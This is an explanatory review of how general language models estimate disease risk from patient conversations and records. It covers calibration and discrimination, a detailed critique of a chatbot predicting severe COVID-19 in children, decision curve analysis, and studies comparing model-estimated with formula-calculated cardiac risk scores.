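# Safety risks of zero-shot and few-shot language models that assess disease risk in clinical conversations

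## How a general language model turns a conversation into a disease risk

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to predict which text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Someone can type that their chest has felt tight since the morning, ask how likely a heart attack is, and get an answer in seconds, although nobody built the program for cardiology. Here the model works as a risk assessor, a system that estimates how likely a person is to have a condition, develop one, or have a bad outcome. The answer may be a number, a category such as "low risk", or advice on how urgently to seek care.

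Doctors have long assessed risk with scores and calculators that statisticians derive from patient records. Both these tools and language models can do harm by underestimating risk, which falsely reassures someone who has or will have the serious outcome, or by overestimating it, which sends people to emergency departments unnecessarily. Language models differ in where their answers come from, and they can more easily reach people nobody has tested them on.

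### A diagnosis, a risk and a piece of advice

A diagnosis names the condition a patient has now. A risk is the probability of a stated outcome within a stated time, such as death before leaving hospital or readmission within 30 days. Triage advice covers how soon and where a patient should be seen. A chatbot can give all three in one sentence, which makes them easy to confuse. Suppose that 3 in 100 people with a certain kind of chest pain are having a heart attack. The most likely diagnosis for any one of them is something else and the risk is 3%, but the right advice may still be to go to hospital at once. A system that always answered "not a heart attack" would miss every heart attack and still be right 97 times in 100.

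Researchers usually test diagnosis, risk prediction and triage as separate tasks. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that runs on a laptop. They gave it published case reports and had it choose among four candidate diagnoses for each. For hospital patients, they asked for the probability of death before discharge. For emergency visits, they asked which of six outcomes the visit would have, including discharge home, admission and transfer. This last task is not quite triage advice, because the model predicts what the hospital will do with the patient and its input already includes the urgency grade from the triage desk. A good score on a test with "triage" in its name may therefore be poor evidence that a chatbot can tell someone at home how soon they need to be seen.

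### No examples, a handful, or thousands

To build a conventional risk score, researchers start with data from thousands of patients whose outcomes are known. They choose predictors such as age, blood pressure and smoking, and fit a weight to each so that the weighted sum tracks how often the outcome occurred. In logistic regression, the most common method, the sum also includes a constant, fitted so that the average predicted risk equals the prevalence, the share of people in the data who had the outcome. This ties the score to the population it was built on.

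In zero-shot use, a general language model receives a description of the patient and a question, but no solved examples of the task. In few-shot prompting, the user adds a handful of solved cases to the prompt without changing the model. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) likened such examples to the past cases that a clinician recalls when judging a new one. Few-shot fine-tuning slightly retrains the model on a handful of solved cases. In *Generative Large Language Model—Powered Conversational AI App for Personalized Risk Assessment*, Roshani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with between 2 and 32 cases for a chatbot that predicts severe COVID-19 in children.

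"Zero-shot" means that a model was given no examples of the task, but it may already have been trained on similar data. Lee and colleagues call their predictions zero-shot, although they had first adapted the model on clinical notes from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied their test patients. The label is still correct, but other hospitals should not assume that the model is as well adapted to their own data.

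### Three ways to draw a risk from a model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token that could come next. To extract a risk, a developer writes out the patient's details, adds a question that calls for "yes" or "no", and has the model compute the logits at the point where the answer would begin. The developer then ignores all tokens except those two and turns their logits into a probability with the softmax function:

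$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the logit for "yes" is 1 and the logit for "no" is 2, the result is 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.27. Roshani and colleagues use this number directly as the child's risk score.

The value 0.27 measures how strongly the model favours one word over another after one particular prompt. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) explains that token probabilities may approximate how often each answer would appear if someone submitted the same query many times. On that reading, 0.27 means that about 27 of 100 repeated runs on this one patient would produce "yes", not that 27 in 100 patients would have the disease. The figure may still match what happens to patients if the model learned the right pattern from its training text, but only a comparison with real outcomes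 can show that.

The number also depends on what the model writes before it answers. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked two openly available models whether each of 3,228 hospital patients would die before discharge. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the favoured answer varied between 0.5 and 1 across patients. When they wrote out their reasoning first, it clustered near 1. For one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the lowest value for any patient was 0.9998. This happened because the written reasoning often gave the answer already. In 71.7% of cases, that model's reasoning ended in an explicit prediction, and once the text states that a patient will probably die, the next word is almost certain. The probability therefore no longer reflected how uncertain the patient's outcome was.

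Outsiders cannot always access these probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* reports that in mid-2025 Google's Gemini did not expose them, and ChatGPT exposed them only for the five most likely tokens.

The second method, which anyone can use, is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates an answer such as "about 15%" the same way it generates any other text. The figure may repeat a published rate, follow from reasoning earlier in the reply, or be influenced by people's preference for round numbers, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. A variant is to ask for a yes-or-no prediction several times and count the answers. Jang and colleagues collected ten answers per patient and used the share that predicted death as the risk. This share measures how consistent the model is, so a model that wrongly predicts death in all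 ten answers gives a risk of 100%.

Researchers can also distort a risk by how they record the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues allowed GPT-4 to answer "I do not know" and recorded each such answer as a risk of 0.50. In one of their two test groups, 31 of 247 patients died, about 13%, so each "I do not know" counted as roughly four times the average risk. The test causes this error, but a reader who saw only the scores would blame the model.

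The third method yields words: "unlikely", "moderate risk", "see a doctor today". Each category implies a threshold, the risk above which the system or the clinician acts, but nobody may have set one for a chatbot. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do. If models also write the words as they read them, a patient told that a disease is "unlikely" will assume a lower risk than the model estimated, which is more dangerous than assuming a higher one. Even an accurate probability can become misleading when a model puts it into words. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models the output of a separate prediction system and had them choose a verbal description for it. The models' choices were consistent but did not match the size of the probabilities, even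 when the models received ready-made summary statistics.

### Measuring whether the answers are any good

The standard measures are easiest to understand with a small example. In an invented group of 100 patients, 10 go on to have the outcome, and a risk assessor gives each of the 100 a risk of 10%, 30% or 60%.

| Stated risk | Patients | Had the outcome | Did not | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
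| 10% | 50 | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| 30% | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| 60% | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |

Suppose a clinic acts on stated risks of 60% or more. It catches 6 of the 10 patients who will have the outcome, a sensitivity of 60%, and correctly takes no action on 76 of the other 90, a specificity of 84%. Of the 20 patients it acts on, 6 will have the outcome, a positive predictive value of 30%. Lowering the threshold to 30%, without changing the model, raises sensitivity to 90% but lowers specificity to 54% and positive predictive value to 18%.

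Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the outcome is among the people being assessed. If only 10 of 1,000 people will have the outcome, the 60% threshold with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 6 of them along with 154 others, so fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be correct. Prevalence can differ by at least that much between emergency department patients and members of the public typing into a phone.

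Discrimination is how well a system ranks people who will have the outcome above those who will not. Its usual measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random case ranks above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table contains 900 such pairs, and counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.79. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. It is poor here, since only 30% of the patients given a 60% risk had the outcome. The average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by group size, is 16 percentage points, or an expected calibration error of 0.16. Dividing every stated risk by ten would leave the AUC at 0.79, because the patients would stay in the same order.

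Real models can also rank patients well while stating inaccurate risks. For death in hospital, Lee and colleagues report a zero-shot AUC of 0.926, slightly above the 0.902 of XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that they trained on the hospital's own records. The calibration error was 0.286, so the stated risks differed from the observed frequencies by some 29 percentage points on average, until the researchers recalibrated them on a small number of local patients. A ward could use such a ranking as it stands to decide whom to look at first, but the uncorrected risks are too inaccurate to tell a family their father's chances. Readers often cannot judge from published results whether a model's stated risks are accurate enough to use, because, as *CURA* (2026) observes, the great majority of studies of clinical language models optimise and report discrimination and pay little attention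 to calibration.

### What changes in real time

These tests use patient records as they stood at a chosen moment. Lee and colleagues make their prediction of death 24 hours after admission, using everything on file by then. Their sample input for the emergency department describes a fictional 67-year-old man with shortness of breath, and includes a heart rate of 118, an oxygen saturation of 91%, low blood pressure and two recent visits that ended in admission. The same man, typing at home, might report only that he is short of breath.

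Information comes out gradually in a conversation, but the model can assess disease risk after any message, including the first. Making an assessment before there is enough information is premature commitment. The information may also lack details needed to interpret it, such as units. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4 read a series of blood protein values without units, assumed the wrong unit, and reported the last value as below normal, with malnutrition or liver disease as possible reasons. When given the unit, it correctly placed the same value within the normal range. A patient copying numbers from a lab report could easily leave the unit out.

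A conventional score usually reaches the patient through a clinician, who may notice if it makes no sense. Real-time assessment also removes this check. In the app that Roshani and colleagues built, the risk appears on the patient's screen as soon as the session ends. The clinician can see it at the same time, but doesn't have to review it before the patient sees it.

### Who uses these systems, and why

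More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026). In January, Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* had reported a company figure of about 200 million. Most of these questions may not involve a disease risk. For a closer estimate of how many people ask about one, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults in June. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 25% use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, and that 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which amounts to asking for triage advice even if the chatbot's makers didn't intend it to give any.

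Clinicians have adopted their own tools just as fast. OpenEvidence, a platform for clinical questions, grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of the queries. The French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports that between 35% and 88% of doctors' questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside their own field. Wrong answers are harder for doctors to spot in those cases. The study counted queries but did not measure whether the answers were correct, and three of its authors work for the company.

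A general model appeals to developers because it needs no training data. Zhu and colleagues had new epidemics in mind, when doctors need predictions before anyone has the records to fit a score. Developers also don't have to reprogram the model for each new disease, and patients can describe their problems in their own words instead of filling in a form. A conventional score cannot match these advantages in the first weeks of an outbreak, but they are weaker where a well-tested score for the same question already exists.

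Speed is the main reason patients use chatbots for health information. In the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 28% of adults use them to get health information quickly and 22% because it costs little or nothing. Fewer people use them because they lack access to care. In a March 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 19% of those who used AI for health information named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider. According to Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*, people in underserved rural communities in the United States send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. For people with no doctor within reach, it is fair to compare a chatbot with a search engine or no advice at all.

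However, that person is not the typical user. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income Americans use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of those on lower incomes, and 44% of adults under 30 do, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. The heaviest users tend to be young and well off, so many of them could have seen a doctor. Serious disease is also rare among them, so a larger share of any alarms will be false.

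## A worked case of a chatbot that predicts severe COVID-19 in children

Roshani and colleagues published their COVID-19 chatbot in March 2025 as a complete proposal for real-time risk assessment, with a conversation, a language model, a score on the patient's phone and a screen for the clinician. They also reported enough figures to work out what the score would mean for patients. Their language models were already dated, as T0 came out in 2021, Flan-T5 in 2022 and Llama 2 in 2023. A model from 2026 might rank the same children much better, but the faults in the design would remain, and they are the main reason to look at the study now.

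### Fifteen answers and one question

The data cover 393 children who came to the emergency departments of two children's hospitals, in Michigan and Pittsburgh, between March 2021 and February 2022. Severe illness, which 109 of them developed, meant that a child needed at least 50% oxygen, a machine to help them breathe, drugs or a heart-lung machine to support circulation, or resuscitation, or died of a related cause within four weeks of discharge. The data include fifteen yes-or-no features for each child, including fever, cough, shortness of breath, a lung examination, an antibody test and health insurance.

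The researchers wrote these features as text in two formats, a list ("fever = yes") and a sentence ("fever is yes"), and gave them to five models. They split the children into 256 for training, 59 for tuning and 78 for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random splits. The table shows the average AUC for some of the models. The language models' results are for the sentence format.

| Model | No examples | 2 examples | 8 examples | 32 examples |
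|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3b | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | – | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | – | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

T0-3b, a small model, had the best zero-shot score, 0.75. Its score fell to 0.65 after fine-tuning on data from two children, and was still below 0.75 with 32 examples. Llama2-7b scored 0.59 without examples, and 0.54 with the list format, which is close to guessing. With 32 examples, logistic regression matched the best language model.

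The conventional methods were trained on at most 32 examples, although each split held 256 training cases. Roshani, Zhou and colleagues (2024) state in the study's preprint, *Generative LLM Powered Conversational AI Application for Personalized Risk Assessment*, that the full training set was available but they chose to look only at small numbers of examples. This is a fair test for the first weeks of an epidemic. A hospital that already has 256 records needs to know how well logistic regression does with all of them, and the study did not test this. XGBoost was an especially weak comparison. It scored exactly 0.50 in every split with up to eight examples, so it had almost certainly learned nothing and was giving every child the same risk.

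Roshani and colleagues claimed in the abstract they first submitted to the journal that language models "consistently outperformed" conventional models. They compared T0-3b's score of 0.75 with no examples to the scores of conventional models trained on two examples. In the published abstract, they are more careful and describe the results at 32 examples as similar.

It is also somewhat unclear what the models were predicting. The published prompt asks whether the description of the patient shows severe symptoms of COVID-19, but the outcome includes events weeks later. If a child has a mild fever on Monday and needs a ventilator the following week, "no" is the right answer to the prompt, but the researchers would count it as an error. The preprint's prompt instead asks whether the patient has COVID-19 at all. *Association of Salivary Micro Ribonucleic Acid Levels* (Hicks, Zhu and colleagues,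 2026) describes what appears to be the same group of children, from the same hospitals and months and under the same ethics approval. Every child in that group was infected, so the correct answer to the preprint's question would be "yes" for all of them. The preprint and the published version report the same AUCs, so readers cannot tell which prompt produced them. Fine-tuned models can learn the intended outcome from their examples even if the question is badly worded, but a zero-shot model must infer it from the question alone.

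### What happens to a parent's reply

In the app, a chatbot asks the questions one at a time, and the parent or child replies in ordinary language. Llama2-7b converts each reply to "yes" or "no". When the session ends, the language model that assesses risk receives only these yes-or-no answers. The clinician receives the original replies as background.

If one parent writes that her son gets a little out of breath on the stairs, and another that her daughter is breathing fast and her lips have looked blue since lunch, the system records both replies as "shortness of breath: yes". If their other answers match, both children get the same score. A paper form with 15 boxes would lose the same information, but a parent filling it in can see that she is only ticking a box. In a chat, she has good reason to think that the system has taken the blue lips into account. Roshani and colleagues list using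 the original replies as a possible future improvement.

The conversion can also go wrong. If the model reads each reply correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about 26% of 15-answer sessions will contain at least one error. The researchers do not report how often the model misreads replies. All their AUCs come from questionnaires that families completed in the emergency departments before the chatbot existed, so they measure only the last step of the app, not the conversation.

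The app also makes a prediction when an answer is missing, after entering the value "none" in its place. This would happen often at home, because few parents can report the result of a lung examination or an antibody test. A careful clinician who lacked both results would want to examine the child before giving an opinion. The app shows a risk score without indicating that two of the 15 facts are missing. The family sees the score as soon as the clinician does, so nobody can catch the problem before it reaches them.

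### Attention weights as reasons

Next to the score, the app lists the "important features" behind it, which it derives from the model's attention weights. As a language model processes a text, it repeatedly updates its representation of each token with information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each of those tokens contributes. Roshani and colleagues average the output layer's attention weights for each feature and present the features with the highest averages as the ones that most influenced the prediction.

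That is a weak basis for an explanation. By the time the text reaches the output layer, earlier layers have mixed information between tokens, so the information at the position of the word "cough" may be partly about fever or age. A large weight also doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the predicted risk. And models often give weight to tokens because of their position in the text, regardless of their meaning.

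The one severe case that the researchers show in detail looks like an example of this last problem. Its top five features are the antibody test, the lung examination, nausea or vomiting, cough and eye redness, which the study numbers 15, 13, 12, 9 and 14. The prompt lists the features in numerical order, so the top five include the four closest to the question. Five features picked at random from 15 would include those four about once in 270 tries. A single case can't prove that position was the cause, but the medical explanation isn't convincing. Hicks and colleagues found cough in 55% of the children with severe illness and 53% of the others, so it hardly separates the two groups. Shortness of breath is not in the top five, although they found it in 50% of the children with severe illness and 17% of the others.

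A developer can check how much each answer affects the score by changing one answer at a time, running the model again and recording how much the risk changes, which takes 15 extra runs per child. The study reports no such check. Without it, a parent who reads that cough was an important reason for the score might relax when the cough gets better, even though cough may not have affected the score at all.

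### How solid is the 0.75?

Each test set of 78 children contains about 22 who became severely ill and 56 who did not. For an AUC of $A$ measured on $m$ cases and $n$ non-cases, a standard approximation by the statisticians James Hanley and Barbara McNeil puts the standard error at

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (m-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{mn}}$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. With $A = 0.75$, $m = 22$ and $n = 56$, the standard error is 0.066. The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.13 either way, so a single split is compatible with a true AUC anywhere from 0.62 to 0.88. Nearly all the trained models in the table above fall within that range.

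Averaging over five splits reduces the uncertainty less than it seems to, because all the splits draw on the same 393 children and any two test sets share about 15 of them. Even a test on all 393 would leave a margin of error of about 0.06. The researchers could have run that test, since a zero-shot model needs no training cases. The standard deviation of 0.04 that they report beside the 0.75 measures only how much the result varied between splits of this one group.

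The 0.75 is also the highest of ten zero-shot results, which average 0.64. The researchers identified their best model by its score on the test children, and the highest of several uncertain scores tends to be too high by chance. They could have used the 59 tuning children to choose a model and then reported its score on the test set. The fall from 0.75 to 0.65 after fine-tuning on two examples may mean that fine-tuning damaged the model, or that the first figure was too high.

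Another flaw favours all the models. The researchers selected the 15 features using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. They did this before splitting the data, so the children later used as test cases influenced which facts the models received. This matters most for the claim about zero-shot use. T0-3b received no solved examples, but the researchers had chosen its 15 facts using several hundred solved cases. In a new epidemic, nobody would have those cases to show which 15 questions to ask.

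Finally, the published table of patient characteristics contains errors. The counts for "service at stores" add up to 413 children instead of 393. The table gives 332 girls and 61 boys, the same two numbers as for children without and with headache, whereas Hicks and colleagues report 203 girls and 190 boys. Other rows seem to have their labels reversed:

| Feature | "Yes" in the chatbot study | "Yes" in the saliva study |
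|---|---|---|
| African American | 178 | 215 |
| Fever | 182 | 211 |
| Cough | 183 | 211 |
| Insured | 6 | 384 |

The chatbot study's table lists 215 children as not African American, 211 as having no fever and 387 as having no insurance. These labels are reversed, though perhaps only in the printed table. If they were also reversed in the data, the mistake would have hurt the language models more than the models they were compared with. Logistic regression learns from the cases whether "fever = yes" goes with higher or lower risk, so reversed labels make no difference to it. A zero-shot model relies on the meaning of the words, and would have read that feverish children had no fever. In that case, T0-3b may be better than its score, and correcting the labels could raise the result as well as lower it.

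### The same score in another thousand children

The researchers looked for a threshold at which each model would catch at least 80% of severe cases, because an AUC does not measure how many cases a model would miss. For zero-shot T0-3b, a threshold of 0.04 gave a sensitivity (recall) of 0.85 and a positive predictive value (precision) of 0.37. The researchers do not report which children they used to choose the threshold. If they used the test children, these figures are also too optimistic.

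The low threshold of 0.04 should worry developers. In their preprint, Roshani and colleagues count a prediction as "yes" when its probability is above 0.5. Anyone who used that cutoff with this model could miss many more severe cases. A parent who saw a risk of 5% on the screen would probably feel reassured, although 5% is above the threshold, and more than a third of the children above it became severely ill.

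The number of false alarms is calculated from the published figures. In 1,000 children like those in the study, about 278 (28%) would become severely ill. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the model flags 236 of them and misses 42. If those 236 make up 37% of all alarms, there are 637 alarms, of which 401 are false. The model therefore correctly does not flag 321 of the 722 children who do not become severely ill, a specificity of about 0.44. The right-hand column applies the same sensitivity and specificity to a group in which 2% become severely ill.

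| Per 1,000 children | 28% severe | 2% severe |
|---|---|---|
| Severe, flagged | 236 | 17 |
| Severe, missed | 42 | 3 |
| Not severe, flagged | 401 | 544 |
| Not severe, not flagged | 321 | 436 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 37% | 3% |

The lower figure is closer to the prevalence among children whose families would use an app. Funk, Florin and colleagues (2022), in *Outcomes of SARS-CoV-2–Positive Youths Tested in Emergency Departments*, followed 3,221 infected children in eight countries. Within 14 days, 3.3% of all the children and 0.5% of those sent home from the emergency department had a severe outcome. Their definition of a severe outcome is narrower than that of Hicks and colleagues, which explains part of the gap between the two studies. The rest probably comes from how the studies recruited patients. Hicks and colleagues enrolled a convenience sample of children who came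 in while the research team was at work, and 52% of them were admitted to hospital, compared with 23% in the international study. At a prevalence of 0.5%, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would be correct.

Sensitivity and specificity may also change. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where it is rare. Children at home are often at an earlier stage, so those who will become severely ill look less ill than the ones in hospital, and the healthy ones look healthier. If sensitivity fell to 0.70 and specificity rose to 0.60, the model would miss 6 of the 20 severe cases per 1,000 instead of 3, falsely reassuring those families, and raise 392 false alarms instead of 544. Still only about 3% of alarms would be correct.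 Hicks, Zhu and colleagues (2023) similarly warned in *Saliva microRNA Profile in Children with and without Severe SARS-CoV-2 Infection* that their data from these hospitals might not apply to outpatient settings, where most illness is mild.

Fine-tuning on a few cases would not fix this, since the researchers used equal numbers of severe and non-severe examples, which can teach a model that half of all children become severely ill. Newer models can get base rates wrong even without examples. In *Affective-ROPTester* (2025), a Qwen-2.5 model was asked about the risk of an eye disease in premature babies. It classified only 19% of cases correctly because it tended to predict medium or high risk, although 70% of the cases were low risk.

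### When it is better to escalate every child

A system that misses 42 severe cases and raises 401 false alarms may still be useful, depending on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* turns that judgement into a threshold. Let $P$ be the benefit of escalating a child who will become severely ill, for example by calling the child in for an urgent examination, and let $L$ be the harm of escalating one who will not. For a child with risk $p$, escalation is worthwhile when $pP > (1-p)L$. The two sides are equal at a threshold $p_t$, where

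$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{L}{P}$$

Someone who would escalate at a risk of 10% therefore treats one missed case as being as bad as nine false alarms. With this exchange rate, true and false alarms can go on one scale, called net benefit. In the form given in *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, with $TP$ true alarms and $FP$ false alarms among $n$ patients, it is

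$$NB = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

A model has to beat both escalating everyone and escalating no one, which always has a net benefit of zero.

If the model's probabilities were accurate, its threshold of 0.04 would suit someone who would escalate a child's care at a risk of 4% or more. For that person, each false alarm subtracts 1/24 as much as finding a severe case adds. In the emergency department group, the model finds 236 severe cases per 1,000 children and raises 401 false alarms, for a net benefit of 236 − 401/24, or about 219. Escalating every child finds all 278 severe cases and raises 722 false alarms, for a net benefit of 278 − 722/24, or about 248, so this person would do better escalating every child than using the model.

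Escalating every child catches 42 more severe cases than the model does and raises 321 more false alarms. The two policies are equally good when $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is 42/321, which gives a $p_t$ of about 11.5%. Below that, escalating every child is better. Above 37%, the model's positive predictive value, escalating no one is better. With the model set at this threshold, it helps only people whose own threshold for action is between about 11.5% and 37%. In the group with 2% severe illness, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.7% to 3%.

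Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest reading the threshold as a preference, which here depends on what escalation involves. Few people would wait for an 11.5% risk before having a clinician examine a child who might need a ventilator, but many would want at least that much risk before giving the child one of the last hospital beds. The researchers behind the chatbot do not specify which action their score is meant to trigger, so readers cannot tell from the study whether the model would do more good than harm.

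Clinicians in an emergency department were already examining the children in the study, so the score would be useful there only if it improved on their judgement. The study does not compare the two, but the admission figures from Hicks and colleagues allow a rough comparison. Clinicians admitted 104 of the 105 children with severe illness, which is unsurprising because the treatments that define severe illness are given in hospital. They also admitted 35% of the children who did not become severely ill, whereas the model would have flagged 56% of them. The clinicians had vital signs and often blood tests, which a parent's yes-or-no answers do not include.

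## Testing accuracy, and choosing between estimating a risk and calculating it

In the COVID-19 chatbot, a language model estimated the patient's risk itself. A developer can instead have the model extract facts from the conversation or the patient's records, and have an ordinary program put them into a validated formula, which is one that researchers have tested on patients whose data they didn't use to build it. A formula always gives the same risk for the same facts, and anyone can check the calculation, but it works only when the facts it needs are available.

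Researchers can test either design by comparing its answers with real outcomes, which shows whether its predictions come true. Comparing them with an expert panel's answers or an established score shows only whether they agree, and the panel or score may itself predict poorly.

### Three heart scores from real hospital letters

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from a heart centre in Berlin. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, work out risk scores from patients' discharge letters and test reports. For 179 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, the models worked out CHA₂DS₂-VASc, a score for the risk of stroke, and HAS-BLED, a score for the risk of major bleeding. For 76 patients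 with a severely narrowed aortic valve, they worked out EuroSCORE II, a score for the risk of dying after heart surgery.

The researchers tried three set-ups, all without solved examples:

- **Model alone.** One prompt contained all the patient's documents and asked for the finished score.
- **Retrieval.** The model answered a separate question about each item in the score, with the help of passages that a search program found in the medical literature. A program then calculated the score.
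- **Extraction plus formula.** The model again answered separate questions and a program calculated the score, but the prompts contained experts' instructions on how to recognise each item in a letter.

Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same documents without seeing the treating physicians' scores, and a third settled their disagreements. The main measure was whether each method put patients in the same risk category as these experts. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

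$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The table shows averages over the three scores and, for the models, over all six.

| Source of the score | Agreement with experts (alpha) | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Models with retrieval | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Extraction plus formula | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

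The retrieval set-up also used a program for the arithmetic, so arithmetic can't explain the gap between 0.39 and 0.78. The experts' instructions made most of the difference. One instruction was to count diabetes if the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was high enough, even if the letter never mentioned the disease. A hospital that connects a chatbot to a calculator without such instructions should not expect 0.78. The instructions may also be suited to the way doctors in Berlin write letters, and nobody has tested them elsewhere.

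One score, HAS-BLED, pulls down the physicians' average of 0.31. They had recorded it for only about 36 of the 179 patients, and their agreement with the experts on those was −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Their average for the other two scores was about 0.5. Some physicians may also have copied old scores from earlier letters, so the study measures the scores recorded in routine care rather than how well doctors can score patients with the definitions in front of them. Routine scores were unreliable long before language models. *Discrepancy Between Clinician and Research Assistant in TIMI Score Calculation (TRIAGED CPU)* found that emergency clinicians and researchers gave the same chest-pain score to only 42.5% of 501 patients.

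Roeschl and colleagues did not check which patients later had a stroke, bled or died. Using a language model to extract the inputs and a formula to calculate the scores reproduced the experts' scores well, but this method can't predict outcomes any better than those scores do.

### Why the models failed at EuroSCORE II

Working alone, the models got between 92% and 93% of individual items right on average, whichever score they were working on. They differed in what they did next. CHA₂DS₂-VASc is a sum of small whole numbers, and for every model the stated total matched the sum of its own items more than 97% of the time. EuroSCORE II is a logistic regression, so the model also has to turn the weighted sum, $y$, into a risk:

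$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \dots \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{e^y}{1+e^y}$$

The prompt did not supply the weights, so a model had to recall them from training, multiply, add and then apply the exponential function. For five of the six models, the stated risk matched the risk calculated from the model's own items in at most 15.8% of patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better, but some of its results also could not be reproduced from the items it listed.

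A small error in the sum can change a patient's risk category. If $y$ should be −3, the risk is 4.7%, which is in the middle category (4% to 8%). If $y$ is miscalculated as −2.4, the result is 8.3%, which is in the highest category. Most of the models overestimated this risk.

Simple scores avoid this problem, but a single misread item can still change the treatment. For example, a letter about a hypothetical 68-year-old man with atrial fibrillation might give an HbA1c of 7.4%, which is in the diabetic range, without using the word "diabetes".

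| CHA₂DS₂-VASc item | Points available | Read correctly | Diabetes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 75 or over | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke or clot | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Disease of the arteries | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Age 65 to 74 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female sex | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2** | **1** |

At 2 points, he has a clear reason to take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots, but at 1 point he may go without it. Among 142 real patients with a recorded score, extracting the data and applying the formula correctly identified 11 who should have had an anticoagulant according to the experts' scores but whose physicians had judged otherwise. This method also found two who may not have needed one, and missed two whom the physicians had also missed.

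Models can also add points wrongly. HAS-BLED counts high blood pressure only if the upper reading is above 160, but models working alone often gave the point to patients whose pressure was well controlled. CHA₂DS₂-VASc does count treated high blood pressure, so the same mention of it in a letter can add a point to one score but not the other. If a patient has 2 correct HAS-BLED points, the extra one raises the total to 3, which counts as high bleeding risk, and a doctor might then hesitate to prescribe the anticoagulant.

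### Heart risk, suicide risk and readmission

A formula alone may be enough to correct the models when notes are short and tidy. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, without giving them examples, on 30 invented outpatient notes of 100 to 200 words. The models had to place each patient in one of three European risk categories. For most people aged 40 to 69, this means calculating SCORE2, the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or similar event, and applying thresholds that depend on age. Patients with certain conditions, such as kidney disease, go straight into a category. The prompt included neither the formula nor the thresholds.

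The researchers measured agreement with a panel of three cardiologists using weighted kappa, which works like alpha but here counts a two-category error four times as heavily as a one-category error. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.69, and GPT-5 Nano lowest, at 0.40. Eight practising clinicians scored 0.52 together, and between 0.15 and 0.93 individually. In the published results table, eight of the eleven models scored at least 0.52, although the article's text gives the number as five. However, six models confused the lowest risk category with the highest at least once, which no clinician did. Ten of the eleven models also underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which makes false reassurance the more likely error.

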